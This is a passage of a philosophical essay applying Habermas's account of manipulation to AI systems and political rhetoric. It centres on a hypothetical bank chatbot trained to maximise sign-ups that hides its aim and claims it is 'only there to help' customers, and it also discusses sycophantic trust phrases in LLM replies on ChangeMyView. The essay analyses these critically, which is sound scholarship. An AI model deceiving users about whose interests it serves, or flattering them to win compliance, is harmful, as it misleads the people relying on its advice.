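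Spahn also places persuasion between communicative and strategic reason, partly because he associates communicative reason with symmetrical relations and strategic reason with asymmetrical ones. That association fits Habermas's theory badly, because two companies bargaining hard over a price are in a symmetrical position and both act strategically.

Symmetry is more central to *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, a paper Spahn wrote with Philip Nickel. Nickel and Spahn call communication symmetrical if each side can weigh the other's reasons and respond, so that either might change its mind. Most persuasive devices of the time allowed no reply. Their designers had to guess users' values in advance, and users could not test whether a device deserved their trust. They therefore recommended technology that adapts to its users' values and worries while still promoting the desired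 social value.

Version B adapts to its users. If the customer writes that she is worried about locking her money away, the next answer will address her worry, because answers that did so led to more sign-ups. Her objection changes the wording of the answer but not what the developers rewarded. In version B, the ability to respond, which Nickel and Spahn saw as a remedy, makes the disguise more convincing.

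### Who conceals the aim in version B?

The deployer version has some support in Habermas's text, since he extends his description of strategic actors to collective ones (p. 204). A bank can therefore be a strategic actor, and it can act through others. If S had sent a neighbour's boy who knew nothing about the burglary to ask H for the money, the manipulator would still be S, not the boy.

However, S would have told the boy what to say, while nobody at the bank wrote the adviser's sentences. Habermas describes the concealed use of language for success as something a speaker does with her own speech acts (p. 202), and the bank is not the speaker in any ordinary sense. This difference seems minor, because a bank that pays its salesmen by commission and introduces them to customers as advisers also leaves the wording to others, yet it has arranged the misunderstanding and profits from it.

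Knowledge is a bigger difficulty, because manipulation in Habermas's sense requires an actor who knows about the deception. Perhaps one manager chose sign-ups as the score because they are easy to count, a colleague in marketing thought of "your savings adviser", and neither considered the combination. Then nobody at the bank knows that the customer has a false impression. But the bank would learn of the combination from the first serious complaint, and if it then changed nothing, it would be manipulating its customers knowingly.

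The system version does not easily explain the difference between versions B and C. They differ only in whether the bank chose to display the notice at the top of the chat. If version B is concealed strategic action and version C is open, the difference lies in what the bank did.

But the model's answers can add to the concealment. Suppose a customer asks version B whether anyone gains if she signs up, and it replies that it is only there to help her. The bank may not have foreseen this reply, although it rewarded whatever led to sign-ups. One can still describe this as the bank's concealment, carried out by means it did not choose.

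That description no longer works when nobody wanted the effect. Suppose the bank tries to build version A but measures accuracy by asking customers whether an answer helped. Customers like reassurance, so training produces an adviser that plays down the drawbacks of every account. A defender of the system version can point out that training favoured this effect and that the effect depends on a misunderstanding. On the deployer version, there is no strategic actor. The bank has been careless, which comes close to manipulation in Klenk's sense but not in Habermas's.

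## The case that language models are neither communicative nor strategic actors

Philosophers who hold that only persons can act in Habermas's sense reject the system version. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the savings adviser in version A, B or C aims at agreement or at success.

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), Paolo Monti, a philosopher at the University of Milan-Bicocca, argues in detail that chatbots take part in conversations without being communicative agents. He mentions strategic action in only one sentence and never asks whether a chatbot might be capable of it, so the claim that language models are not strategic actors needs separate arguments.

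### Performance without competence

Monti begins with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, her use of it. A tired lecturer who loses her way in a long sentence performs badly, but her competence is intact. In 1970 Habermas extended the idea of competence from grammar to conversation. He uses "communicative competence" to mean the practical knowledge of how to address other people, including knowing what one vouches for by speaking.

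Monti thinks chatbots perform impressively but lack the underlying competence. He explains this through Habermas's account of validity claims, in which a claim to truth relates the speaker to the objective world, a claim to rightness relates her to the social world she shares with her hearers, and a claim to sincerity relates her to her own inner life. Monti denies that a chatbot has any of these relations, though sincerity raises separate problems.

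Suppose the savings adviser generates the sentence "Our two-year account pays more than your current account." According to Monti, any truth claim the sentence carries derives from sentences that people wrote, because the model has no experience of the world to check it against. If the customer then objects that an adviser should have asked about her debts, she is appealing to what people in certain roles owe each other, and the model has never had such a relationship with anyone.

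Readers still make sense of a chatbot's text, but Monti thinks they do so only "as if" it had an author with reasons. Habermas holds that we understand a text by grasping why its author thought it justified. For example, a historian puzzled by a medieval remedy asks why the physician expected it to work. If the savings adviser invents an interest rate, there is no such reason for the customer to find, because the figure came from word prediction and not from a mistake about something the adviser had seen.

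In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) reach a similar view from the study of conversation. They argue that ChatGPT does well in dialogue because generating text and understanding it are separate abilities, and that it relies on human users to repair the conversation when something goes wrong.

Monti's argument relies only on Habermas's modest point that people who make claims stand in certain relations to the world and to each other. It does not require Habermas's stronger idea that everyday claims are meant to be universally valid. The American philosopher Richard Rorty long disputed that idea, and Monti grants that the criticism has some merit.

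### Linguistic machines

According to Monti, chatbots lack communicative competence and are also not communicative agents. One reason is that Habermas's agents recognise each other as accountable. They acquire that status by growing up among people who ask them for reasons and give reasons in return, whereas a model learns from the written record of such exchanges.

Monti's other reason is that language models, unlike communicative agents, cannot question whether the rules they follow are good. If a bank forbids its human advisers to mention rival banks, an adviser can obey, ignore the rule or try to talk his manager out of it. Monti gives the example of a chatbot whose developers have banned certain words. He writes that it cannot use the words, contest the ban or revise it.

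Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines", speakers that perform well in conversation without being communicative agents. Someone who talks to a chatbot may come to see her own needs differently, but the chatbot cannot do the same. Developers could narrow this gap by building chatbots that show the sources behind their answers. Monti thinks this would at least treat users as people who are owed an explanation, but would not make the exchange reciprocal.

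Monti (2024) was more generous to language models in an earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse*, which called them authors and "co-participants" whose contributions are more than the output of a tool. He credited them with a "structurally derivative" communicative competence, derived from the people who wrote the training text. By 2026 he mentioned this derivative competence only as an exception to his claim that models lack proper competence. The earlier paper also discussed at length how AI could help people without rhetorical training join public debate, while the later one is mostly about what AI may do to its users' language and values. But both papers deny that models are communicative agents, for much the same reasons, so the new label adds less to the argument than it seems to.

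Monti could accept the apparently rival view in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on Elena Esposito's use of the theory of Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist and long-standing opponent of Habermas. On this view, an algorithm takes part in communication if its output prompts understanding in the person who receives it. Inequality between the two sides shapes their communication but does not rule it out. Luhmann's concept does not require the speaker to have any particular orientation, so a machine can communicate in his sense without being a communicative actor in Habermas's.

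### An argument for letting machines in

Crosato's *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs* (2024) introduced the journal issue that contained Monti's earlier paper. In another paper in that issue, *Ricercare l'intesa con una macchina* ("Seeking understanding with a machine"), Capriati (2024) is much readier to admit machines, arguing that nothing in Habermas's theory of discourse excludes them in principle.

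Capriati considers only machines whose behaviour people can neither fully predict nor fully explain afterwards. He suggests that such machines act by their own rules and so have a kind of autonomy. He accepts the odd consequence that the machines people understand least are the best candidates for conversation, arguing that with a perfectly transparent device there would be no understanding left to seek.

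Capriati then considers the objection that machines cannot understand anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing a word of the language. He concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for manipulating symbols, does not understand what it produces. Capriati cites a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who imagined a machine that reproduces the nerve activity of a Chinese speaker's brain. He holds that the burden of proof lies with those who would exclude machines, since the debate has not shown that machines cannot understand. He also responds to the objection that machines have no interests to bring to a discussion, arguing that they can have goals and that goals are enough.

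Much of this reasoning is weak. Unpredictability does not establish autonomy, since roulette wheels are unpredictable too. Failing to prove that machines cannot understand leaves the question open. And having a goal, as a thermostat does in some sense, is not enough to be affected by a new heating law in the way that tenants are.

Capriati argues more convincingly that people judge whether others understand them by how those others behave, so if a machine passes the same tests, consistency seems to require the same verdict. The customer cannot look inside a human adviser's head either. This is a problem for Monti if the relations he says machines lack are hidden inner facts, but many of them are public. A human adviser has colleagues and a professional reputation, and he can be ashamed of bad advice or lose his job over it. The customer could find out these things without reading his mind,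 and a machine would not gain them by being fluent in the chat.

### Do the premises fit the agents of 2026?

Some of what Monti writes describes older chatbots. Citing papers from 2022 and 2023, he holds that developers control outputs mainly by selecting training data and by using content filters, which block certain words or requests. But on the same page he mentions training on human feedback, which changes the model itself, so a rule the model learns in training is not a barrier between it and the user. If asked whether it is fair to keep quiet about rival banks, a current model can make a respectable case that it is not.

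Current agents can also consult sources. An AI savings adviser with access to the bank's rate table can look up today's rate and correct an earlier answer. Monti may reply that looking something up is not experience, but human advisers also get their rates from a table, and we still take them to be making truth claims. His premise about truth now seems the weakest of the three.

It is harder to say whether agents can revise the rules they act on. A columnist in Financial News (2026) was shocked that agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post and people can watch, appeared to think for themselves and share opinions. This is weak evidence, since people have written many arguments about rules and a model trained on them can continue such arguments. The agents in the experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo adapted their style to a notice about who was watching, which also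 falls far short of questioning an instruction.

Breaking a rule would not show that language models can renegotiate one. A better test would give a group of agents a rule that hampers their work and let them discuss it. Researchers would then check whether the agents replace the rule for reasons they can state, and whether they follow the new rule even when they would gain by breaking it.

Even if they passed, Monti could still draw on a comparison in his 2024 paper, which discusses Habermas's worry about people whose parents had them genetically modified before birth. Habermas fears that they would have a permanently unequal relationship with their designers, because the two sides could never exchange roles. Monti suggests in a note that such modification differs from education much as programming a computer differs from growing up in a culture. Training a language model falls somewhere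 between the two. The model learns from a culture's texts, but its developers choose what to reward and can retrain it if they dislike the result. A daughter can reproach her parents for how they raised her, and they have reason to answer, but models and developers do not yet have a comparable relationship.

The claim that models cannot contest rules is much less plausible now than when it was made. But Monti's conclusion about communicative agency can rest alone on the claim that models are not accountable members of a community, which remains plausible.

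### Whether strategic action takes less

Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, draw a sharper line than Monti does. They hold that systems like ChatGPT seem to belong to communicative action but do not support it, and should stay confined to instrumental action. In a summary of the article, they argue that ChatGPT merely produces probable sentences, is biased, and makes assertions that change over time. They write that it is unreliable "and therefore not sincere". The inference does not hold, because a person who gets every date wrong is unreliable but may still believe what they say.

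Their term "instrumental" also applies to only some uses of a language model. Habermas defines instrumental action as intervening in the world of things by following technical rules, whereas strategic action is directed at other people. A man who gets ChatGPT to shorten a letter acts instrumentally, much as if he were mending a tap. The term does not fit version B, where the sign-ups depend on influencing the customer's decision. If the model cannot act, the bank is acting on her strategically while she believes she is consulting an adviser.

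But nobody has yet shown that the model cannot act strategically. Monti, in his one sentence on the subject, describes strategic action as selecting suitable means to established ends, and he does not require that the actor chose those ends. If training for sign-ups establishes an end, version B may well fit this description, even if it fails every test of communicative competence. Similarly, a chess program cannot discuss whether chess is worth playing, but its opponent has good reason to treat its moves as directed against her.

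One could reply that a chatbot has no stable goal. Monti reports research that treats a language model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, any of which the right context can elicit. If the bank had only instructed its adviser to sell accounts, it could turn the adviser into a consumer advocate just by rewriting those instructions. This reply is less convincing for version B, because training produced its tendency to win sign-ups. The reply would also exclude people who are strategic actors, such as a salesman who changes employers and sells against his old firm the next day.

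A better reply, though it defends less of the case, is that manipulation requires an understanding of communicative action. A manipulator in Habermas's sense knowingly passes off his action as communicative, so he must understand what communicative action involves. A toddler who doesn't know what a promise is cannot make a lying promise, even if he has learnt that saying "I promise" gets him biscuits. Manipulation therefore requires some of the competence that Monti denies to chatbots, although the kind of strategy a chess program uses does not.

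A cuckoo chick gets food from birds that are not its parents because they mistake its begging calls for those of their own young. Biologists can call this deception without supposing that the chick knows it is deceiving. Version B may work on its customers in a similar way, and Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's concept of functional strategic action would cover that. Habermas's definition would cover it only if the model, unlike the chick, knows it is deceiving the customers. The view that only persons qualify is therefore stronger for manipulation than for strategic action in general.

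### Who answers for a machine that cannot act

If the model is not an actor, any manipulation must come from a person or company. Monti divides people's responsibility for AI text into attribution and answerability. Attribution means disclosing that an AI wrote the text and who brought it into the conversation. Answerability means being ready to respond when someone contests its claims. He denies that this responsibility simply passes to a single person, because developers are not responsible for a chatbot's sentences in the way they are for their own. Owners, developers, users and people who pass the text on share the responsibility, and the judgment in each case depends on who played the decisive part.

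This suits an AI-written leaflet that thousands of people forward before a referendum. In version B the decisive part is easier to find, because the bank both set the reward and kept quiet about it. An outside firm that trained the model shares the blame if it knew how the bank would present it, while a customer who passes the advice on to her sister in good faith bears little of it.

Answerability also covers cases that don't count as manipulation. The bank with the overly reassuring adviser deceived nobody on purpose, but its customers can still demand that somebody explain why the drawbacks were left out. Attribution helps the customers of version B much less, because they already know they are chatting with a machine.

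### Colonisation, value capture and domination

Critics who doubt that machines act can also describe the harm without assuming a manipulator. Martineau and colleagues do so with Habermas's idea of the colonisation of the lifeworld. In 1981 Habermas argued that modern economies and administrations coordinate people through money and power, so people do not have to agree on much. A shopper and a supermarket need only settle the price. Habermas accepts this in the market, but he speaks of colonisation when money and power take over activities that depend on people reaching an understanding, such as bringing up children. A school that pays pupils to behave, for instance, no longer has to convince them that they should. Fuchs, in *Reason and Communication*, counts this idea among the parts of Habermas's legacy that remain useful for studying the media.

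Martineau and colleagues call chatbots "imperialist" agents because people use them for more and more activities, at work and in private, which leaves less room for communicative action. They also call chatbots agents of "derealization" because they give people the illusion of communicative action. Their summary gives the example of a romance with a chatbot, which is easier than one with a person because users can tailor it to their preferences. The example illustrates the concern but does not show how many people now struggle to talk to each other.

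The parallel with Habermas is also looser than it looks. Money lets people deal with each other without talking, whereas ChatGPT supplies talk in any quantity, and asking it how long to boil an egg does not bring money or power into the conversation. Version B fits his idea much better, since the bank's income determines which reasons the customer is likely to hear, even though she still discusses reasons.

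Monti redescribes the harm as value capture, a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when a person's values are rich or still forming, an institution around her offers an explicit and usually simplified version of them, and this version comes to dominate her reasoning. The savings customer may want security, money to help her daughter, and not to have to think about her savings every month, but after a few chats about returns, she may judge everything by the interest rate.

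Monti thinks that chatbots can capture values more subtly, because they adapt their language to each user and need not simplify. This fits poorly with Nguyen's definition, which requires the institution's explicit version to take over "in unmodified form". If a chatbot phrases things differently for every user, it is unclear whether there is a single version to take over. Monti's evidence is also indirect. He cites research suggesting that models absorb censorship and reflect their creators' ideology, but this research concerns what models generate, and a user may read a slanted answer without changing what she values.

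Monti thinks linguistic value capture can become a form of domination, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Monti's clearest case is a company that filters out certain political opinions while the people affected have no say. He also counts chatbots' erratic use of evaluative language as an arbitrary element, but this seems a mistake. Erratic weather interferes with people's choices without dominating anyone, and Pettit himself holds that only an agent, which may be a company, can dominate. Domination therefore still requires an actor, though that actor can be the bank.

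Domination also differs from manipulation in that it lies in a capacity, so a bank may dominate its customers before it has misled any of them. Version A's customers depend on a bank that could start rewarding sign-ups tomorrow without telling them. Version C's customers have read the notice, but they have no more say than the other customers in what the bank rewards. A critic who spoke only of domination could object to all three versions, but would have trouble explaining why version B's customers have a special complaint.

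## The case against the divide: rhetoric, emotion and narrative

Some critics dispute where Habermas divides social action, which philosophers who argue over whether the bank or the model acts in version B usually accept. Most of these critics write about democratic politics, where speakers openly try to move people. They hold that a speaker can aim at an effect on her audience without manipulating anyone. If they are right, honest campaigners may count as manipulators along with swindlers under a theory that starts by separating agreement from influence.

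Suppose a town is about to vote on a flood wall that would cost each household 40 euros a year. A campaigner speaks at a public meeting on the hill, where no house has ever flooded. She has figures on the damage, but she begins with Ruth, who lives by the river and spent a night on her roof with her grandson while the ground floor filled with water. The story is true, and Ruth has agreed to let her tell it. The campaigner has told it before and knows that people go quiet when the boy asks whether the fish can get into his bedroom, so she slows down there. She wants her listeners to feel some of Ruth's fear and then vote for the wall.

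This is not communicative action under the strict formula of 1981, which allows only illocutionary aims, because the campaigner plainly wants to make three hundred people uneasy about the river.

### Consoling, encouraging and winning votes

Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, argues that the formula makes democratic politics unintelligible. A politician has to win, and she can win only by reaching an understanding with a majority, so understanding is both her end and her means. Habermas wants to classify whole actions as either communicative or strategic, so he insists that the terms do not merely name two aspects of the same action. Plot sides with the sociologist Hans Joas, who thinks the distinction holds only between aspects. On that view, the politician's campaign speech would have both aspects.

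Plot also objects to Habermas's choice of examples. In 1981 Habermas illustrated perlocutionary effects with unpleasant examples, such as frightening, misleading and humiliating people. But people also console, encourage and give hope by what they say. Plot complains that Habermas picks manipulative examples every time, and even accuses him of hiding information to get the result he wants, which is what Habermas says manipulators do.

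This is fair to the 1981 book, where a table of the types of interaction lists perlocutions only under strategic action (p. 165), but it isn't true of everything Habermas wrote. The 1988 essay, which Plot quotes on another point, gives an example in which money pleases Y's wife, and Habermas finds nothing wrong with a speaker who wants to please her.

Plot also argues, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, that a group of three or more works differently from a pair, and that Habermas is wrong to model public speech on a dialogue between two people. The brother with the van can ask his sister what she means by noon, but in a full hall nobody controls how people interpret Ruth's story. It may encourage one listener, while another, who resents the tax, takes it as moral blackmail. This makes it hard to say when a town has reached an agreement. The size of the audience matters less for manipulation,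 because whether the campaigner is hiding something doesn't depend on how many people are listening.

A town doesn't need everyone's agreement either. Habermas wrote that a consensus reached through argument must rest on identical reasons that convince all parties in the same way. In a passage that Plot quotes, William Rehg and James Bohman, who otherwise work within his theory, call his insistence on unanimity unnecessary and, in a complex and plural society, implausible. Dropping the requirement would also leave more room for rhetoric. If one neighbour may vote for the wall because of Ruth and another because of house prices, a speaker can reasonably address them differently.

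### Young on greeting, rhetoric and narrative

Suppose that Ruth comes to the meeting herself. She speaks in dialect, loses her thread and cries, and the chairman thanks her kindly and returns to "the facts". The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "internal exclusion" for cases like this, in which people are allowed into a discussion but not listened to.

Theories of deliberative democracy hold that democracy requires public discussion as well as votes. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, credits Young with showing that these theories asked who could take part but paid too little attention to what counted as a proper way of speaking. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young recommends greeting, rhetoric and narrative as forms of communication in addition to argument.

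She uses "greeting" to mean that participants should explicitly acknowledge the people they want to persuade. The campaigner might begin by saying that she knows 40 euros is a lot for some households on the hill. This shows her listeners that she has thought about who they are, although it gives them no reason to build a wall. Chambers recalls that when she first read the book, she wondered what greeting had to do with the serious business of democracy. She came to think that people will not take in each other's reasons unless they first feel acknowledged.

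Young uses "rhetoric" to mean how people say things rather than what they say. Chambers reports three arguments for it. First, a speaker may use a dispassionate tone to pass off his own interests as neutral, as an engineer hired by one side of a dispute might do by reading out cost tables in a flat voice. Second, demanding a neutral tone tends to silence people who speak in another idiom, most of whom already have little power. Third, a speaker who wants to move a particular audience has to attend to what those people need, which a speaker with no particular audience in mind can neglect.

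Young connects narrative with situated knowledge, which is what people know because of their position in society. Ruth knows how fast the water came up the stairs and that she couldn't hear the siren indoors. People on the hill could not have worked this out by arguing among themselves. Her story is therefore evidence, and the fear it arouses may be part of understanding what it shows.

These arguments are convincing against anyone who distrusts emotion as such, but Habermas's three conditions of manipulation don't mention emotion. S manipulated H when he asked her for the money, even though his sentence contained no rhetoric. Young doesn't regard rhetoric as harmless, and she ends the same chapter with a section on the dangers of manipulation and deceit. As its title suggests, *Young’s communicative democracy as a complement to Habermas’ deliberative democracy* treats her theory as an addition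 to his, which seems right, at least on manipulation.

### The social critic and the persuaded listener

Bohman went further than Young in wanting to change the classification itself. According to his abstract in PhilPeople's *James Bohman*, he argued in a 1988 article that illocutions and perlocutions overlap in important ways. He places "communicative perlocutions" between the two, and social critics use these when they speak to change people's beliefs. Gormley reports in *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn* that Bohman, in a later book, recommends irony and jokes for breaking through biases shared by a whole community.

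For example, many people on the hill may think that those who live by the river knew what they were buying. Damage figures will not change their minds, and may even confirm their view. So the campaigner says, "Quite right. And when the hill road collapsed, I'm sure we all told you that you knew what you were buying." The whole town paid for the road. She doesn't mean "quite right", and she wants to embarrass her listeners. If she had announced that aim first, they would have been on their guard.

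The remark therefore seems to fail Habermas's test, since she could not have declared her aim at the outset. Yet her listeners see what she has done a second later, and those who change their minds can explain that they were holding the riverside to a rule they had never applied to themselves. H, by contrast, takes back her agreement when she learns about the burglary. This suggests an amendment to the test, which goes beyond Bohman's abstract but fits his intermediate class. A speaker may keep quiet about an effect in advance if the hearer would still stand by her response after learning how the speaker produced it. The surprise party called for a similar correction.

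The political theorist Bryan Garsten defends persuasion on the grounds that the listener takes an active part in it. In a 2006 book that Gormley quotes, Garsten observes that a man who says "Alright, you have persuaded me" is describing something he has done, although the grammar makes him sound passive. Garsten calls this the audience's "active independence". A campaigner doesn't produce votes as a cook produces a meal, because her listeners have to judge what she tells them.

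This is very close to Habermas's view that the hearer must give her agreement freely (p. 218). Garsten's argument helps to reconcile rhetoric with Habermas's theory. It shows that the word "persuasion" covers both sides of his division, and that trying to persuade people need not mean treating them as objects. But some people will vote for the wall without having judged anything. One man may simply be unable to stop thinking about the boy and the fish. The campaigner can't prevent that, but she can also tell him about the cost and the engineers' doubts and give him time to think.

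### What Habermas can allow the campaigner

Habermas can answer most of these critics directly with his 1988 test, because the campaigner could openly declare her aim. She could say, as everyone in the hall has probably guessed, that she is telling Ruth's story because she wants people to feel what a flood is like and vote for the wall.

Suppose instead that Ruth's street lies outside the area the wall would protect, and the campaigner knows this but doesn't mention it. Or suppose a construction company that hopes to build the wall is paying the campaigner. Ruth's story is still true, and the audience is just as moved. But in both cases the campaigner is manipulating her listeners, because she relies on a false impression and some of them would vote differently if they knew the facts. The emotion in the story doesn't explain the difference between these cases and the first.

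The campaigner's technique is harder to classify than her aim. If she announced that she always slows down at the fish because it makes people go quiet, the pause would work less well. Habermas need not require her to announce it, just as a teacher need not announce that she is about to raise her voice. But suppose the campaigner tested stories from twenty survivors on audiences and kept Ruth's because it won the most votes, although Ruth's night was far worse than anyone else's. Some listeners would feel cheated if they learned this, because they had taken Ruth's experience to be fairly typical, so the campaigner could not disclose how she chose the story without losing votes.

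His second answer is that a conversation can include strategic elements if, as a whole, it aims at understanding, which he allowed in 1981 (pp. 167–168). He had in mind the opening phase, when people's interpretations of the situation often overlap too little for them to coordinate anything. People on the hill don't know what a flooded house is like, so the campaigner gives them some idea of it before the discussion turns to money. If someone then asks whether pumps would be cheaper, she has to consider it, even if she may lose the argument.

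This answer is less satisfactory than the first, because almost any remark can be part of some larger whole. A salesman could claim that his flattery opened a conversation that, as a whole, aimed at understanding. To reject that claim, we have to ask what he would do if the customer understood fully and decided not to buy.

It also accepts rhetoric only as a way to start deliberation. Gormley calls this the supplementing approach and criticises other deliberative democrats for it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, for instance, praise Senator Carol Moseley Braun for her tears and shouts when the US Senate debated renewing a patent on an insignia with the Confederate flag, yet they describe her speech as a "nondeliberative" step that provoked deliberation. Gormley thinks this preserves the picture of deliberation as pure argument that Young attacked.

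Alves, in *Performance and Critical Theory*, finds Habermas himself similarly cautious. Habermas grants that mass protests can draw attention to an issue and that aesthetic expression can sometimes take the place of an argument. But according to Alves, he never allows expressive behaviour to raise normative claims of its own. When Ruth weeps before the council, she may be telling its members that they owe her something, and Habermas would want someone to put that claim into words.

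The criticism seems justified for public debate. Ruth's story contains some of the best evidence people will hear about the wall, so it does more than prepare them for the discussion. But Habermas could accept this without changing his definition of manipulation.

### How the critics tell good rhetoric from bad

Critics who accept rhetoric in public debate still need a way to exclude demagogues. In *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, Chambers looks for one in Plato. She argues that he objected to orators mainly because they make speeches and don't stay to answer questions, not because they are passionate, since Socrates also speaks of philosophy with passion. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus gives a long speech and then tries to leave, but the others make him stay and defend it. Chambers calls rhetoric "plebiscitary" when the speaker wants to win over as many people as possible with as little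 challenge as possible. Since mass politics can never become one big dialogue, she hopes instead that its rhetoric can become more deliberative.

This standard is sensible for the campaigner, who meets it if she stays and deals honestly with the question about pumps. It works badly for version B of the savings adviser, which responds to every question a customer types. Version B can flatter customers one at a time while answering their questions, although Plato thought that face-to-face questioning restrains the flattery that a crowd invites.

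John Dryzek's *Rhetoric in Democracy* (2010) discusses a distinction between bridging rhetoric, which reaches across a social divide, and bonding rhetoric, which draws one side closer together. Ruth's story could be bridging when told on the hill and bonding when told at a rally by the river. Dryzek thinks giving priority to bridging rhetoric is a step in the right direction but sometimes misleads. He prefers to ask whether rhetoric promotes an effective deliberative system that links competent and reflective people.

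Gormley reports that Dryzek, applying this test, admits that the Australian politician Pauline Hanson was not averse to racial stereotyping but credits her with making the country more deliberative on balance, because neglected points of view took shape around the controversy. Gormley asks why the people she stereotyped should accept that treatment for the sake of better deliberation. Dryzek's test also doesn't identify manipulation. If the campaigner had invented Ruth and the invention had started the town's first serious debate about floods, the deliberative system might have gained, but the campaigner would still have deceived her audience.

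Gormley turns to Aristotle, who treats rhetoric as an art with standards of its own. The orator's task is to find credible grounds for a judgement and show them to the audience, using argument, emotion and her own character. An orator who just stirs up anger can win a vote without practising rhetoric well, much as a pool player can win by distracting her opponent without showing any skill at pool.

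Gormley also draws on the Aristotle scholar Eugene Garver, who holds that a speaker can prove something to people only if they realise she is trying to prove it. Gormley concludes that a manipulator of emotions depends on concealing her intention. Garver supports his point about proof by claiming that nobody can trust a speaker without being aware of it. That claim seems wrong, because the customer trusts "your savings adviser" without thinking about it, which is partly why the customer is easy to mislead. But the point about proof doesn't depend on that claim.

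Gormley concedes that a manipulator can use every technique of rhetoric. Aristotle distinguishes an orator from a sophist by the speaker's purpose. Gormley therefore stops looking for a principle and leaves the audience to judge speakers by their choices. Listeners can ask questions that the campaigner with twenty stories would be uncomfortable answering, such as why a speaker picked this example and gave it so much weight.

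So a theory of rhetoric designed to be more welcoming than Habermas's still identifies manipulation by the speaker's concealed purpose. The critics have good grounds for rejecting the 1981 version, which classed perlocutions as strategic. But their own ways of separating persuasion from manipulation either miss cases like version B or rely on concealment, as Habermas does.

### Three models on ChangeMyView

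The critics wrote about human speakers, who usually have some idea of why they chose a warm phrase or a sad story. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, studied such phrases in text from language models. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

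Dönmez and Falenska took 13,504 posts on social and political subjects from before 2016, when no language model could have written the comments. They gave the posts to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the line "You have one chance to change my view." They compared the models' replies with 7,254 human comments that had earned a delta, using automatic classifiers to estimate which of nine "social dimensions", such as knowledge, support, trust and conflict, each text expressed. The models all date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

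Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often in opening phrases such as "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second rarest dimension in the successful human comments. The models' odds of expressing support were also more than six times as high, but their odds of conveying knowledge were 47 per cent lower. Knowledge was the dimension most closely associated with success among the human commenters.

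In the last part of the study, the researchers recruited US residents online and showed them 100 posts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo and a human comment that had earned a delta. Three people rated each pair, and in 83 per cent of cases the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Majorities also agreed with 92 of the model's replies, compared with 66 of the human comments.

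This is weaker evidence of persuasive power than it sounds, because the raters were not the people the replies were meant to persuade. Every human comment in the sample had changed the poster's mind, while no poster saw the model's reply. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the raters could only speculate. The raters' own opinions may also have influenced their guesses. In 42 cases they agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of these they also picked that reply as the more persuasive. The study shows what onlookers find convincing, which matters on a public forum, but it doesn't show that the model would have earned more deltas.

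The connection with Habermas is also loose. Dönmez and Falenska describe conveying knowledge, building trust and signalling similarity as "illocutionary intent". In Habermas's terms, telling someone you understand him is an illocutionary act, but winning his trust by saying so is a perlocutionary effect. Since the classifiers measure wording, they can't distinguish a commenter who wants to reach agreement from one who only wants a delta.

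Dönmez and Falenska call replies sycophantic when they match the social dimensions of the post, and the term misleads them here. GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely than the successful humans to respond to knowledge with knowledge. That could be flattery, but one would also hope for it from someone responding to a factual argument.

### "I understand your perspective"

A trust phrase from a machine, such as "I understand your perspective", might be harmless rhetoric or a pretence. Alves draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who noticed that people often say "of course" or "yes, yes" to win a listener's sympathy and follow convention. A speaker at a seminar thanks the audience whether or not she feels grateful, and nobody accuses her of lying. If readers take the machine's phrase as a polite opening too, it doesn't deceive them. This holds even if many replies begin with it, since people say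 "good morning" to everyone and it is still polite.

Greeting, in Young's sense, is more than politeness because it means acknowledging particular people. When the campaigner mentions the households for whom 40 euros is a lot, people on the hill can tell that she has thought about them. A phrase that would suit any post on the forum doesn't show this, but the rest of the reply can make up for it. One poster argued that atheists in Western countries do not face meaningful persecution. If a reply then restated his argument fairly and addressed the word "meaningful", he would have some reason to accept that it dealt with his view, whatever he believed about machines' ability to understand.

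Other readers may take the phrase as a sign that someone has considered their opinion and found it reasonable, and so become less wary. If they would become wary again on learning that the model generates such phrases in reply to almost any post, the phrase works on them only by giving a false impression. Posters on ChangeMyView know that others are trying to persuade them, because they asked for it, but they might still be wrong about how much attention their own post received.

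It does not follow that anyone manipulated them. Dönmez and Falenska asked the models for a change of view, not for expressions of trust. Manipulation in Habermas's sense requires someone to know about the false impression and use it. A bank would be manipulating its customers if it learned that "I understand your worry" made them less likely to ask about withdrawal penalties, and kept the phrase for that reason.

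We can't tell from the ratings how readers interpreted the phrases. The raters' preference hardly varied with whether the replies relied on trust or knowledge, but every model reply in the sample expressed trust, so there were no model replies without it for comparison. A better experiment would let posters read replies to their own posts, with the trust phrases removed for one group and left in for a second. A third group would see the phrases and a note that the model produces them in nearly every reply. If the phrases changed as many minds in the third group as in the second, they would be rhetoric of the kind Young defends, but if they helped only in the second group, they would depend on a pretence.

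## Does Austin's distinction support the account?

The campaigner for the flood wall could tell her audience what she wanted from them and still get it, so she passes Habermas's 1988 test. An early version of that test appears in his 1981 reading of Austin, but there he drew the much stronger conclusion that anyone who uses words to produce a perlocutionary effect has to hide that aim. On that view, the campaigner would be a concealed strategic actor even if she were frank, because she wants to make her listeners uneasy.

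Habermas turned to Austin to solve a problem in his theory (pp. 121–122). He wanted to analyse single speech acts, such as assertions and requests, to explain how people reach agreement. But people also make assertions and requests to get their own way, which seems to make speech acts a poor model of agreement. Habermas had to show that getting one's way is a secondary use of speech, and he thought that Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects showed this.

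### Four criteria

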